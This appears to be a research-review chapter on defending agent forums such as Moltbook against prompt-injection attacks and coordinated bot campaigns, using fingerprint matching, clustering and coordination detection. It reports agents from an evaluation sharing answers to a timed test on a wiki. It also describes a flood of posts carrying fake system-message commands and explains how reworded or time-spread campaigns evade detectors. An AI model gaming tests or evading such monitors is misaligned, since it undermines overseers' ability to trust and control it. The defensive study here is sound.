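SimHash is a fuzzy hash for text that engineers have used to find near-duplicate web pages. It gives each word in a message a code of ones and zeros. At each position, the message's code takes the more common value among the word codes. For example, a three-word message with the word codes 1011, 0110 and 1001 gets the code 1011.

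The usual way to compare two such codes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. Replacing one word in a long message changes the code at only a few positions, so the distance stays small. A full paraphrase replaces most of the words, so the distance can be large even though the meaning is the same.

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) at Microsoft developed *BinaryShield*, which fingerprints messages based on their meaning. Microsoft runs several AI services that have to keep their users' data separate. When one service detects an attack, privacy rules prevent it from sending the text to the others, since the text may contain personal data and the detector may have flagged an innocent user. The service can send the fingerprint instead.

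The process starts after another detector flags a message. Software replaces personal details, such as names and account numbers, with placeholders. An embedding model then converts the remaining text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the main tests, each list had 768 numbers.

BinaryShield keeps only the sign of each number, recording positive numbers as 1 and all others as 0. The resulting 768-bit code takes up far less storage than the original list and makes it harder to work out what the message said.

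To protect the text further, BinaryShield flips some of the bits at random. Each bit keeps its true value with probability

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where α is a setting chosen by the operator. At α = 0, p is one half and the fingerprint is pure noise. Gill and colleagues used α = 2 in their main comparison. Since e² is about 7.389, p is 7.389 / 8.389, or about 0.8808, and each bit has a 0.1192 chance of flipping. Over 768 bits, that comes to 0.1192 × 768, so about 92 bits are expected to flip.

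The service then sends the fingerprint to the other services. They fingerprint the messages in their own logs the same way, look for any within a chosen Hamming distance, and report only the number of matches.

Because of the noise, even two copies of the same message will not match perfectly. If each service flips bits independently at α = 2, the copies disagree at any given position with probability 2 × 0.8808 × 0.1192, or about 0.21. On average, they differ at about 161 of the 768 positions, whereas two random codes differ at about 384. The threshold has to lie between these figures, and in one of the tests the best value was 276.

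A higher α means less noise and better matching, but also less privacy. The F1 scores below are for matching attacks with their paraphrases.

| α | Chance that a bit keeps its value | Expected flips in 768 bits | F1 on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 336 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 207 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 140 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 | 88.1% | 92 | 0.94 |
| 3.0 | 95.3% | 36 | 0.95 |

The privacy guarantee applies to each bit separately. At α = 2, a published bit is about 7.4 times as likely to be true as flipped. But a message determines all 768 bits, so the guarantee for a whole message is much weaker. Gill and colleagues did not test whether someone could reconstruct a message from its fingerprint, and Thorley mentions signs that AI systems can reverse some older kinds of hash. Reconstruction is a minor concern on a public forum, where anyone can read the posts, but a serious one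 for direct messages and a company's internal handoffs.

### How well BinaryShield finds reworded attacks

For the main tests, Gill and colleagues took attacks and harmless prompts from a public collection. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword the attacks, either by replacing between one and 20 words with synonyms or by paraphrasing the whole text. They then paired each attack with its reworded version, which should match, and made an equal number of pairs from unrelated harmless prompts, which should not match.

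With up to ten synonyms swapped in, SimHash and BinaryShield were both nearly perfect. With 20, SimHash had an F1 of 0.96 and BinaryShield 0.99. On paraphrases, SimHash fell to 0.77, while BinaryShield reached 0.94 (92% precision and 95% recall). A host that mainly faces lightly edited copies could therefore use SimHash, which doesn't need an embedding model.

The paraphrases still looked like attacks. In a check on 500 of the originals, a detection system that included Microsoft's own attack detector flagged 80.4% of them and 78.0% of the paraphrases. This doesn't show that the paraphrases would still have worked on a model.

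The harmless pairs made the test easier than a forum would be, because two unrelated prompts are easy to tell apart. A forum also has harmless posts on the same subject as an attack, including warnings about it. Damianakis and Psounis point out that ordinary embedding models group texts by meaning, such as their topic, rather than by how an attack is constructed. A warning about a cryptocurrency scam could therefore get a fingerprint close to the scam's, while the same trick applied to hotel bookings could get a distant one. When Damianakis and Psounis instructed an embedding model to represent how a prompt was constructed, the agreement between its groupings and their labels was about halfway between chance and perfect, clearly better than without the instruction.

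Even unrelated messages can match by mistake if the list of known attacks is long. BinaryShield's precision and recall on paraphrases imply that about 8% of the unrelated pairs matched. A host would have to compare each post with every fingerprint on its list, so if the errors were independent, a harmless post would have a better than even chance of matching at least one fingerprint on a list of ten. To reduce these false matches, the host would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more paraphrases.

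Gill and colleagues got more encouraging results when they searched large logs. They mixed a fixed set of attacks into up to 100,000 real user messages, most of them harmless, and searched for the counterpart of each attack. In the largest log, BinaryShield ranked the right entry first in 79.2% of searches and among the top five in 92.9%. Full embeddings, without the noise or the reduction to single bits, ranked it first in 85.3%. Log size made little difference, as BinaryShield ranked the right entry first in 81.1% of searches with 10,000 entries.

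In about four out of five searches, the attack's counterpart was the closest match in the log. This suggests that a stricter threshold could work for many attacks, but the test used a different embedding model from OpenAI, so the result may not apply to the 768-bit version. Every search also had a correct match to find, much like an investigator's search of old logs for attacks related to a known one. A moderator has to decide whether a new post matches any known attack at all, and the 79.2% is not a detection rate for that task.

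Matching speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. BinaryShield compared 968 attacks with 100,000 log entries in 0.38 seconds, while the same comparison with full embeddings took 14.52 seconds. On a forum like Moltbook, where a post stays in the "new" feed for ten minutes at most, most of the delay would come from detecting the first copy by other means.

None of the tests used messages between agents, and all of them were in English. The main collection consisted of harmless prompts, included for comparison, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that users type to get around a model's safety training. Gill and colleagues count jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. But on a forum, a payload may be one sentence in a long, otherwise ordinary post, and a fingerprint of the whole post would probably reflect mostly the ordinary text.

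The design assumes that the sender has no access to the fingerprints, the logs or the details of the defence. This assumption is reasonable inside one company, but secrecy is harder to ensure when many hosts share a list. Gill and colleagues did not test senders who know how the fingerprint works and write messages to avoid a match. When GPT-4o paraphrased the attacks, it was instructed only to preserve the intent of each one.

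### Indicators of prompt compromise

Security teams have long exchanged "indicators of compromise", such as file hashes and internet addresses that point to a break-in. The security researcher Thomas Roccia has extended the idea to "indicators of prompt compromise", which are patterns in prompts that suggest someone is misusing a model. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises his proposal, which has four categories: manipulation of the model, abuse of its legitimate functions, suspicious patterns and abnormal outputs. Suspicious patterns include reused templates, which are the most similar to what hash-matching detects. Abnormal outputs include leaked passwords, which a forum host could notice if a hijacked agent posted them in a reply.

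Sharing known attacks depends on someone releasing them. In a text in the AI Incident Database, Roccia notes that an Anthropic report on misuse did not give the exact prompts, so he could only infer what the attackers might have typed and base detection rules on that.

The security company dogesec tried to fit these indicators into STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats. STIX has objects for files, internet addresses and domains, but none for natural language, so dogesec defined one. Dogesec records the prompt in one object and the judgement about its intent in another, along with a confidence score. Analysts can then revise their judgement without changing the record of the prompt.

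This first version matched prompts by their exact text. In a follow-up, dogesec concluded that exact matching fails when someone rewords the prompt, and replaced it with rules for Roccia's tool NOVA. A NOVA rule can combine keywords, similarity of meaning and evaluation by a language model. The rules come from PromptIntel, Roccia's online collection of hostile prompts, and dogesec showed how to convert each record into STIX.

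A NOVA rule can cover many wordings, but it is less simple than a hash. Two hosts that compare the same hashes will get the same result, but if a rule relies on a language model's output, hosts that use different models may get different results. Such a rule is in effect a small classifier, and it may have the same trouble distinguishing an attack from a warning about it.

dogesec also raises a more basic objection, which is that a harmful prompt may look harmless out of context. A request for a list of customers is routine in a sales team's workflow, for example, but probably an attempt at theft if it comes from a stranger on a public forum. Content classifiers have the same weakness, but a shared indicator also carries its creator's verdict to hosts whose readers have different tools and permissions. NOVA rules don't solve this if they examine only the text of the prompt.

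Hosts could follow GIFCT's practice of treating a match as a reason to look at a message, with each host deciding what to do about it. That would work better if hosts also told one another which entries had been wrong, and whoever governed a shared list would have to encourage them to do so. At the end of 2024, only about 2% of the hashes in GIFCT's database had any feedback from members. The PromptIntel record that dogesec used as its example had no ratings.

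## Grouping similar messages

Hash-matching can find copies of an attack only after someone has judged the first one harmful. Clustering doesn't need a known example, so a host can notice that 200 posts contain the same offer before anyone has decided whether it is a scam. Someone still has to judge each group, because clustering also groups harmless messages such as greetings.

In *When Agents Talk*, the firm 10a Labs used clustering to study 228,684 Moltbook posts from about 39,500 accounts, dated 28 January to 13 February 2026. These are only some of the posts agents made in that period, since *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counts 371,221 on 9 February alone.

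### From text to groups

10a Labs describes how it processed posts with more than 50 comments. It removed empty and very short posts, which left 4,943, and translated posts in other languages into English. An embedding model then turned each post into a long list of numbers, as in BinaryShield.

Distances between such long lists are hard to use for grouping, because most texts end up about equally far apart. A program called UMAP links each post to its nearest neighbours, then searches for shorter lists that keep those neighbours close. 10a Labs used it to produce two numbers per post for drawing a map, and ten per post for grouping.

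Another program, HDBSCAN, then searched for dense regions. It gives each post a core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour (10a Labs set k to 3). It then treats the distance between posts a and b as

max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

where d is the ordinary distance. Suppose two posts are 0.2 apart, but one has few neighbours and a core distance of 0.5. HDBSCAN treats them as 0.5 apart, so one chance resemblance doesn't pull an isolated post into a group. The program then gradually tightens the distance at which posts count as linked. Groups break up as it does so, and HDBSCAN keeps roughly those that hold together over the widest range of distances. It leaves all other posts ungrouped. 10a Labs also required at least ten posts per group.

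The result was 98 groups. The largest, with 294 posts, was about agents' long-term memory, and another, with 113, was about malicious add-ons and whether to trust other people's code. 10a Labs named each group by condensing the 15 words that best distinguished it from the rest into a short label. The group sizes it lists add up to about 2,850 posts, so more than 40% of the 4,943 posts stayed ungrouped. In *Form Without Function*, HDBSCAN left 64.9% of 587 Moltbook texts ungrouped.

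### The malicious posts

10a Labs used a language model, not clustering, to decide which posts were harmful. The model first labelled each of the 228,684 posts as benign or not benign. It then sorted the 41,793 that were not benign (18.28%) into three classes, choosing the most serious when a post fitted several. It labelled 8,453 posts toxic (3.7% of all posts), 29,449 manipulative (12.88%) and 3,378 malicious (1.48%). The other 513 got no second label.

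Manipulative posts therefore make up 70% of the harmful total, but that label is the least reliable. Experts who reviewed about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that the label may be too broad. It covers pressure, false authority and appeals to urgency, so it could include a post that excitedly urges other agents to back up their memory. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts labelled malicious and confirmed that they showed signs of technical threats. The paper doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with the model.

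10a Labs then clustered the malicious posts, presumably by the same steps, and got 74 groups.

| Group, as labelled by 10a Labs | Posts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated trading signal scam | 207 | 2 |
| Civilizational collapse prediction misinformation | 181 | 2 |
| Cryptocurrency scam links | 112 | 112 |
| AI service scams | 107 | 76 |
| API key theft testing | 100 | 85 |
| Bot spam and vote manipulation | 89 | 1 |
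| Prompt injection attack | 23 | 12 |

A host could have dealt with all 207 trading posts by acting against two accounts. Sixteen of the 74 groups came from only one or two accounts each, and these groups contain 768 posts in total, more than a fifth of all malicious posts.

The 112 posts with cryptocurrency links came from 112 different accounts. One person may have registered them all, since Wiz found that a simple loop could create unlimited accounts. But 112 owners could also have set their agents to promote similar schemes, and 10a Labs doesn't say which happened. The posts got about two upvotes between them, which fits either explanation because throwaway accounts and dull advertising would both be expected to get few.

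Clustering can save moderators a lot of reading. HDBSCAN left 752 malicious posts ungrouped, so a moderator who read all of those and one post from each group would read 826 posts instead of 3,378. The same approach would leave about 2,200 of the 4,943 popular posts to read, a proportionally smaller reduction because fewer of them resemble one another.

Reading one post per group is safe only if every post in the group deserves the same verdict, and 10a Labs doesn't report testing whether they do. It found harmful posts mixed in with ordinary talk about trading and agent tools. Because embeddings mostly reflect topic, a group about malicious add-ons could contain both an attack and warnings about it. A moderator would do better to read several posts from a group before removing all of it.

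Clustering can also reveal kinds of attack that nobody has listed yet. In one group, 10a Labs labelled 63 posts from 37 accounts as a scam to harvest internet addresses. One of the ten groups in *Form Without Function* included posts that followed a single template, showing attack commands alongside their output. Once a moderator recognises such a group, the host can add examples from it to a matching list or a classifier's training data.

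The method will still miss rare attacks. Each group needs at least ten posts, so an attack posted nine times can't form its own group. The 752 ungrouped posts included social engineering, code injection and attempts to steal passwords and keys. 10a Labs also clustered only posts that the model had already labelled malicious, so this step couldn't reveal an attack that the model had labelled as something milder.

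### The floods of 31 January

That limitation probably affected the largest attack in the data. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns on 31 January 2026, totaling 7,179 posts. Both came from two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which 10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled.

The first campaign repeated a slogan about trading votes and doing without humans. It began with one post at 04:24 UTC, apparently a test. At 15:49, thehackerman posted 199 times within a minute, and at 16:06 Hackerclaw posted 4,999 times within a minute. Another 96 posts that evening brought the total to 5,295.

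The second campaign began at 16:33 and consisted of 1,884 posts with a payload that imitated a hidden system message and contained fake commands to upvote posts and follow accounts. The campaign published 1,018 of these posts in one minute and nearly all the others in four bursts between 17:07 and 20:08. Moltbook had no verification test for posting at the time and introduced one in early February.

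The largest malicious group in the study has only 207 posts, far too few to include those 1,884. The model therefore probably gave most of them a milder label, even though they contained injected instructions. If 10a Labs had clustered all the posts before classifying them, the campaign would have stood out as one very large group.

The floods also affect the study's overall figures. If the model labelled all 7,179 posts as harmful in some way, two accounts wrote about a sixth of the study's harmful posts. A host that wants to know how many senders are causing trouble should count repeated posts once.

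Moltbook could have detected both floods without clustering. Either a count of posts per account per minute or a count of identical texts would have shown the burst at 15:49, 17 minutes before the main flood.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia used similarly simple checks to find flooded comment threads in Moltbook data up to October. For each post with at least five stored comments, they checked whether fewer than half of the comments had distinct text and whether the number of distinct authors was less than a fifth of the number of comments. The checks identified 33,578 posts, which made up only 0.8% of the total but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all those stored. A host would need to be careful using the author check alone, because a genuine conversation between two agents would fail it at the eleventh comment.

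### Does similar text mean a common source?

Identical text is weaker evidence of organisation on Moltbook than on a human platform, because duplicates are much more common there. *Moltbook vs. Reddit* (Krishnan, 2026) found that 36.3% of Moltbook messages had an exact duplicate, compared with 0.29% in a Reddit sample matched for length. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) classed 34.1% of nearly 129,000 early messages as exact duplicates. Holtz's data ends at 11:30 UTC on 31 January, before the main floods, so those floods can't explain the 34.1% figure.

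Some of the messages Holtz found were plainly spam, such as 2,050 copies of a cryptocurrency advertisement. Others were stock replies that would suit almost any post, including one that appeared 1,557 times. Holtz also found text that repeated one phrase over and over, and couldn't tell whether it was organised spam or the output of a model stuck in a loop.

Agents may also post the same text because they are following a public template. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts were commands for creating or claiming digital tokens, with a median length of 78 characters. Nearly 110,000 accounts posted nothing else. Outside developers had introduced the format, and a separate website credited tokens to each agent that posted it. Thousands of owners therefore had a reason to make their agents post almost the same line, even if the owners didn't know one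 another.

Some of the accounts may have belonged to the same person, though. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia note that Wiz counted an average of 88 registered agents per owner on Moltbook. The text of the token messages doesn't help a moderator tell whether the accounts posting them share an owner.

The text doesn't show intent either. The malicious groups in *When Agents Talk* include 39 posts from 38 accounts that 10a Labs labelled as a scam involving the same token standard. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, however, treats such commands as ordinary transactions.

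Agents can write similar messages without copying a template, because their models have similar tendencies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers from each. For a typical request, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. For most pairs of models, the answers were more alike than those from pairs of people.

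Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. When two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, their similarity still exceeded 0.8, the threshold *Artificial Hivemind* used as a sign of convergence, in 20% to 32% of cases. The original study's answers did show some convergence beyond this, since pairs of them exceeded the threshold two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

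Their objection matters less to a forum host than to someone studying creativity. Agents replying to the same post are in effect answering the same request, so their comments will be similar whatever the cause. Moltbook's default heartbeat makes this more common by sending many agents to the same new posts.

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) measured how similar the comments in a thread are to each other. It compared every pair among the first 15 comments, using a score that is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

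| Comments compared | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.225 |
| Agents on Moltbook | 0.321 |
| One model given varied personas | 0.458 |
| One model without personas | 0.541 |

Moltbook's comments were more alike than those of people on Reddit, but much less alike than comments from a single model. This comparison is rough because the threads were about different things. People can also score higher than agents on similarity. In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, students who talked without any AI scored 0.40, and many of them had written about football or holiday dinners with friends. A host therefore can't treat the same level of similarity as suspicious on every topic.

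The personas in the table show that one source can also vary its wording. Each persona combined a demographic profile with a writing style and example comments. With these personas, similarity fell from 0.541 to 0.458, even though nobody was trying to hide that a single model had written everything. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made a model's answers more varied. Dissimilar messages are therefore weak evidence that their senders are independent.

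Individual agents can still have a recognisable style. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared five communities on Moltbook with five on the same topics on Reddit. A program trained to guess which community a text came from was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. The Moltbook communities looked more uniform mainly because the same agents posted in several of them. When the test included only authors who posted in a single community, accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and barely changed on Reddit.

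A program trained to identify which of 50 authors had written a text was right 89.6% of the time for agents and 45.8% for people. Part of the difference comes from topics, but a version that used only features of style, such as sentence length, was still right 48.6% of the time for agents and 14.7% for people. A moderator might use such a program to link a suspended agent to a new account with the same style. The link would be uncertain because most agents had similar styles, and a minority with unusual styles raised the program's accuracy. Two agents could also write alike because their owners had installed the same personality file.

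A group of similar posts could come from both the organisers of a campaign and the agents they influenced. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that when one agent in a simulated coding team was assigned to spread an idea, such as concern for whales, agents that took it up could pass it on to others. If a harmful message spread this way on a forum, the host could remove all the posts, but banning every account in the group would also ban agents that had only repeated what they read. To identify the organisers, the host would need other evidence, such as the timing of the posts.

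## Detecting accounts that act together

A campaign can word every post differently, but its accounts must still target the same posts, links or votes to affect them. Detectors of coordinated behaviour therefore examine what accounts do and when, and many can work without analysing what the accounts write.

### What counts as coordination

Coordinated behaviour means that several accounts act together on the same target, whether or not they mean harm. It is easily confused with automation, which is a property of a single account. *Form Without Function* measured the gaps between actions for the 100 most active Moltbook agents that were still posting near the end of its data. The busiest agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so a program was clearly running it, but this doesn't show whether it worked with any other account. The timing of 99 of the 100 agents was irregular, which doesn't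 rule out automation because, as *Autoreflection* (2026) points out, agents also wake off schedule when another account mentions them or when they retry a failed request.

Similar text isn't coordination, since agents that have never met can answer the same post in much the same words.

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* describes a narrower concept, which is deception by a network of accounts controlled by the same person or people to mislead Meta or its users or to evade enforcement. Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated versions of this by hostile actors using false identities, regardless of content. An owner who openly runs 20 agents on a forum is coordinating them but not deceiving anyone. Presenting the same agents as 20 strangers who all recommend one product would come close to Meta's definition. The forum's logs could look identical in both cases.

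Platforms sometimes act against coordinated accounts even when no deception is involved. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reports that Facebook adopted a policy for groups that coordinate to spread harm but don't break its rules on inauthenticity. Facebook immediately used the policy to shut down much of a German network that promoted the Querdenken conspiracy theory. A forum host would similarly have to decide whether to act if agents with honest, separate owners all repeated a harmful instruction.

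### Linking accounts through shared targets

The standard method on human platforms links accounts that repeatedly do the same thing to the same target within a short time. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, used a typical version on Telegram channels. They chose an action, such as posting a particular link, and a time window, such as one hour. For every pair of channels, they counted the matching posts and adjusted the count for how much each channel publishes:

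w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. If two news channels publish 1,000 posts each and have 50 matches, their weight is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If two campaign channels publish 40 posts each and have 20 matches, their weight is 20/40, or 0.5. In early tests without this adjustment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that large news channels ranked above the campaign, because channels covering the same events publish many similar posts.

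The weights form a network in which accounts are points and strong ties are lines. An analyst can look for dense groups of accounts or score each account by its strongest ties, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did using the five strongest.

The method assumes that independent accounts are unlikely to behave so similarly, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025). If independent accounts often act at the same time, a detector needs much stronger evidence of coordination.

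### Bursts of activity on Moltbook

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for coordination in 30 days of Moltbook activity, from 28 January to 26 February 2026. The data covers 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. The study recorded an episode whenever at least five different agents commented on or upvoted the same item within 10 minutes, and merged overlapping windows into one episode.

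The paper reports 5,479 episodes on posts and only 13 on comments. Of the episodes on posts, 98.33% lasted less than a day. The typical values given are 8.78 agents and four minutes, labeled as medians in the text and averages in a table. The 8.78 must be a mean, because a median number of agents would be a whole or half number. The four minutes must be a median, because the 1.67% of episodes that lasted a day or more would alone raise the mean to at least 24 minutes.

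Mukherjee and colleagues compared posts that had episodes of coordination with control posts from the same community and about the same time. The coordinated posts had 506% more engagement in their first five days. Their exposure, which the researchers estimated from saved copies of Moltbook's feeds, was 243% higher.

Accounts linked to the platform may explain part of both differences. The Twitter handle of Moltbook's creator is linked to 2,328 of the agents. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that he created many agents to maintain and test the site. The ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion are all linked to that handle, so their popularity could raise the averages for coordinated posts.

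The comparison also doesn't show that coordination made posts more successful. Some of the difference in engagement follows from the definition, because only posts that attract at least five agents can have an episode. The average post in the data has 1.8 comments, while the average episode involves nearly nine agents. A coordinated post with just one comment from each of those agents would have almost 400% more comments than a control post with 1.8.

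Prominent placement could also cause bursts of replies, rather than result from them. When Moltbook displays a post prominently, more agents see it at once and some of them reply. Alternatively, an unusually interesting post could get both quick replies and a good position in the feed. Matching posts by community and time doesn't rule out either explanation.

The exposure measure also rests on little data. It uses 31 saved feeds with a total of 3,100 sightings of posts, so at least 94% of the 57,465 posts never appeared in those feeds. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the measure as a lower bound on visibility.

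The data also includes few if any individual upvotes, since its 158,924 timed actions by agents almost exactly match the number of posts and comments combined. The episodes must therefore consist almost entirely of comments. A host could check its own voting records for the same pattern.

Dense groups are hard to find in this network. When Mukherjee and colleagues linked agents that had taken part in the same episodes, 99% of the agents fell into a single connected component, and the average agent had ties to about 48 others. An analyst would have to filter out most of these ties before a small campaign could stand out.

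### Labels borrowed from the spam flag

Researchers need labelled examples to train a detector or measure its errors, but nobody has identified by hand which Moltbook accounts were working together. Mukherjee and colleagues instead use weak labels, which are approximate labels taken from another source, in this case Moltbook's own spam flag. They label a post or comment as a coordinated spam target if Moltbook flagged it and several agents engaged with it in a short burst. They label an agent as coordinating if it repeatedly took part in such bursts on different targets or in different communities.

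Any mistakes in the spam flag carry over into these labels. If Moltbook missed a campaign, the accounts in that campaign are labelled as uncoordinated. An agent that replied to several spam posts to warn others could get the same label as the accounts promoting them. A detector trained on these labels may therefore learn to recognise accounts that are active around flagged posts, and score well even if it can't identify organisers.

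The paper is also inconsistent about how much the flag shaped its main results. One section defines the 5,479 episodes by timing alone, but elsewhere the paper describes them as products of the spam-based labels. The 506% figure could therefore refer to busy posts in general or only to busy spam.

Mukherjee and colleagues planned to measure how long spam stayed up before Moltbook flagged it, but they report no results for this delay. They defined it as the time from an item's creation to the first crawl that found it flagged, with categories from under an hour to over a week. The measure would have been coarse, since 59 crawls in 30 days is about one every 12 hours, and half of the bursts were over within about four minutes.

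### Synchrony without a plan

Simultaneous activity is much less suspicious on a forum where agents read posts on a timer. Suppose, as an illustration, that 15 agents each check Moltbook every 30 minutes, the default interval according to Zenity. Their timers started at random moments, and each agent answers the same new post the next time it checks. All 15 answers arrive within half an hour, so the expected number in any 10-minute window of that half-hour is

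15 × 10/30 = 5

The rule in *MoltGraph* would flag these agents every time. The half-hour splits into three 10-minute windows, and at least one of them must contain five or more answers, because four in each would total only 12. Even 13 agents would trigger the rule, although none of them knows that the others exist.

Real agents don't answer every post, but a large forum has many more than 15 agents. If 3,000 agents run on such timers, about 1,000 of them check the forum in any 10 minutes, and only one in 200 of those has to reply to produce a burst of five. Moltbook's fast-moving "new" feed concentrates the replies further. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between pairs of agents came from comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, which suggests that many agents find one another this way.

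Accounts can also repeatedly act at nearly the same time without coordinating. Two timers that run one minute apart today will still run one minute apart tomorrow unless something interrupts them. With 1,000 agents on 30-minute timers, each agent has about 67 others that wake within a minute of it on every cycle. If they all read the same feed, some pairs will repeatedly respond to the same posts within a minute of each other.

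Some teams of agents synchronise for legitimate reasons. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a group that researchers ran on Moltbook for a week to study how personality settings, models and safety rules affect behaviour. All the agents used the same instruction file and woke about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions each. In every session, they followed the same steps in the same order. A coordination detector would be right to link these agents, but a moderator who treated the link as proof of abuse would be wrong to ban them.

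### Agents that converged on a wiki

Agents can also pick the same targets by copying what they see. In June 2026, thousands of agents from an OpenAI evaluation began editing a small German wiki to share answers to a timed test, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames that had edited pages about the test.

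The wiki had no index, so newcomers looked at a list of recent edits. Their chance of choosing a page roughly equaled its share of the last 100 edits. Each new edit put the page back at the top of the list, where the next agents would see it. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that either created a page or picked one at random from the list. The simulated agents had no goals and didn't know what the pages were about. At least five agents met on 19% of the simulated pages, compared with 21% of the real ones.

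The agents' names converged too. They contained 4,128 pieces in total, such as "Research" or "Scout", but only 256 distinct ones. De Marzo and colleagues found that newcomers used a piece about as often as it appeared in the names they could see. The agents all came from one company's systems, but their names were similar because each agent made up a name that resembled the visible ones. On a human platform, a moderator might instead take such similarity as a sign that one person had registered all the accounts.

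Copying may not fully explain the shared markers. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, compared the edits with the wiki's log of page requests. Some newcomers used a standard coordination marker even though the first page they wrote on had none. Of these, 40.2% had previously requested another page with such a marker, compared with 31.7% of newcomers who didn't use one. Lütje first took this as evidence that the markers spread from page to page, but withdrew the claim because other differences between the agents could explain the gap. Agents that share a model may also act the same way in the same situation without communicating.

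The agents on the wiki were sharing test answers, so their activity wasn't harmless. But neither explanation for their convergence requires an organiser, and a moderator who assumed there was one might waste a lot of time looking for them.

### Swarms that vary their text and timing

Schroeder and colleagues use the term "malicious AI swarm" for a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. A swarm adapts to the responses it gets, needs little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. It differs from an ordinary botnet, in which accounts follow a fixed script, and from a campaign in which people use AI to write posts but make the decisions themselves. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components already exist, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous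 swarms are in wide use.

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade older detectors by varying their language and posting rhythms. Their article is mostly a forecast, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested the idea. They added artificial campaigns to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, without posting anything to Telegram itself. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, which mixed a fictional claim written by a language model with ordinary posts as cover.

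The table gives the AUC for five kinds of detector. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen campaign channel higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
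| Shared links | Posts contain the same link | 1.00 | No link | About 0.5 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day | 1.00 | One vague post per channel a day | 0.87–0.94 |

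Comparing meaning worked best, even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The AUC for quiet campaigns was also high, at 0.87 to 0.94. But an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would find at most one campaign channel, because some ordinary channels resemble one another more closely than campaign channels do.

Lowering the threshold produces many false alarms. When it was low enough to catch 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect, the detector also flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels. It flagged 29% of the channels that collect and relay open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources were the most likely to be mistaken for a campaign. On an agent forum, the detector might similarly flag honest agents that all summarise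 the same news feed.

### Campaigns among agents

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also put campaigns into a simulation in which language-model agents ran 100 of the 120 ordinary channels, and every detector failed. The detector that compares meaning had identified one of these campaigns perfectly in the real data, but its AUC fell to 0.61 in one run of the simulation and 0.58 in another. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

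The main reason was that the ordinary agents already looked coordinated, because they all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model. Their median score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the same kind of channels in the real data. The campaign channels also diluted the signal by publishing about 45 cover posts a day in the simulation, compared with 10 in the earlier test.

Forums like Moltbook could face this problem too, but the simulation probably overstates it. All the simulated agents ran on one model, Qwen2.5-72B, which also wrote the campaign's posts. Moltbook's agents use various models and personality files, and its comment threads are much less uniform than threads written by a single model. A host would need to measure how similar its own ordinary agents are to one another before trusting a detector's threshold.

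Campaigns can also persuade ordinary agents to join in. In the simulation, Antonakaki and Ioannidis showed some agents a campaign's reworded posts. Within a week, 15 ordinary channels had restated its claims in their own posts, 46 times in one run and 31 in another. Of the roughly 65 ordinary channels that the detector wrongly flagged in each run, 11 had restated the claims. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that separating organisers from the agents they persuaded will require evidence other than content, such as account history and the direction of influence.

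A coordinated campaign may not have a human organiser. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control.

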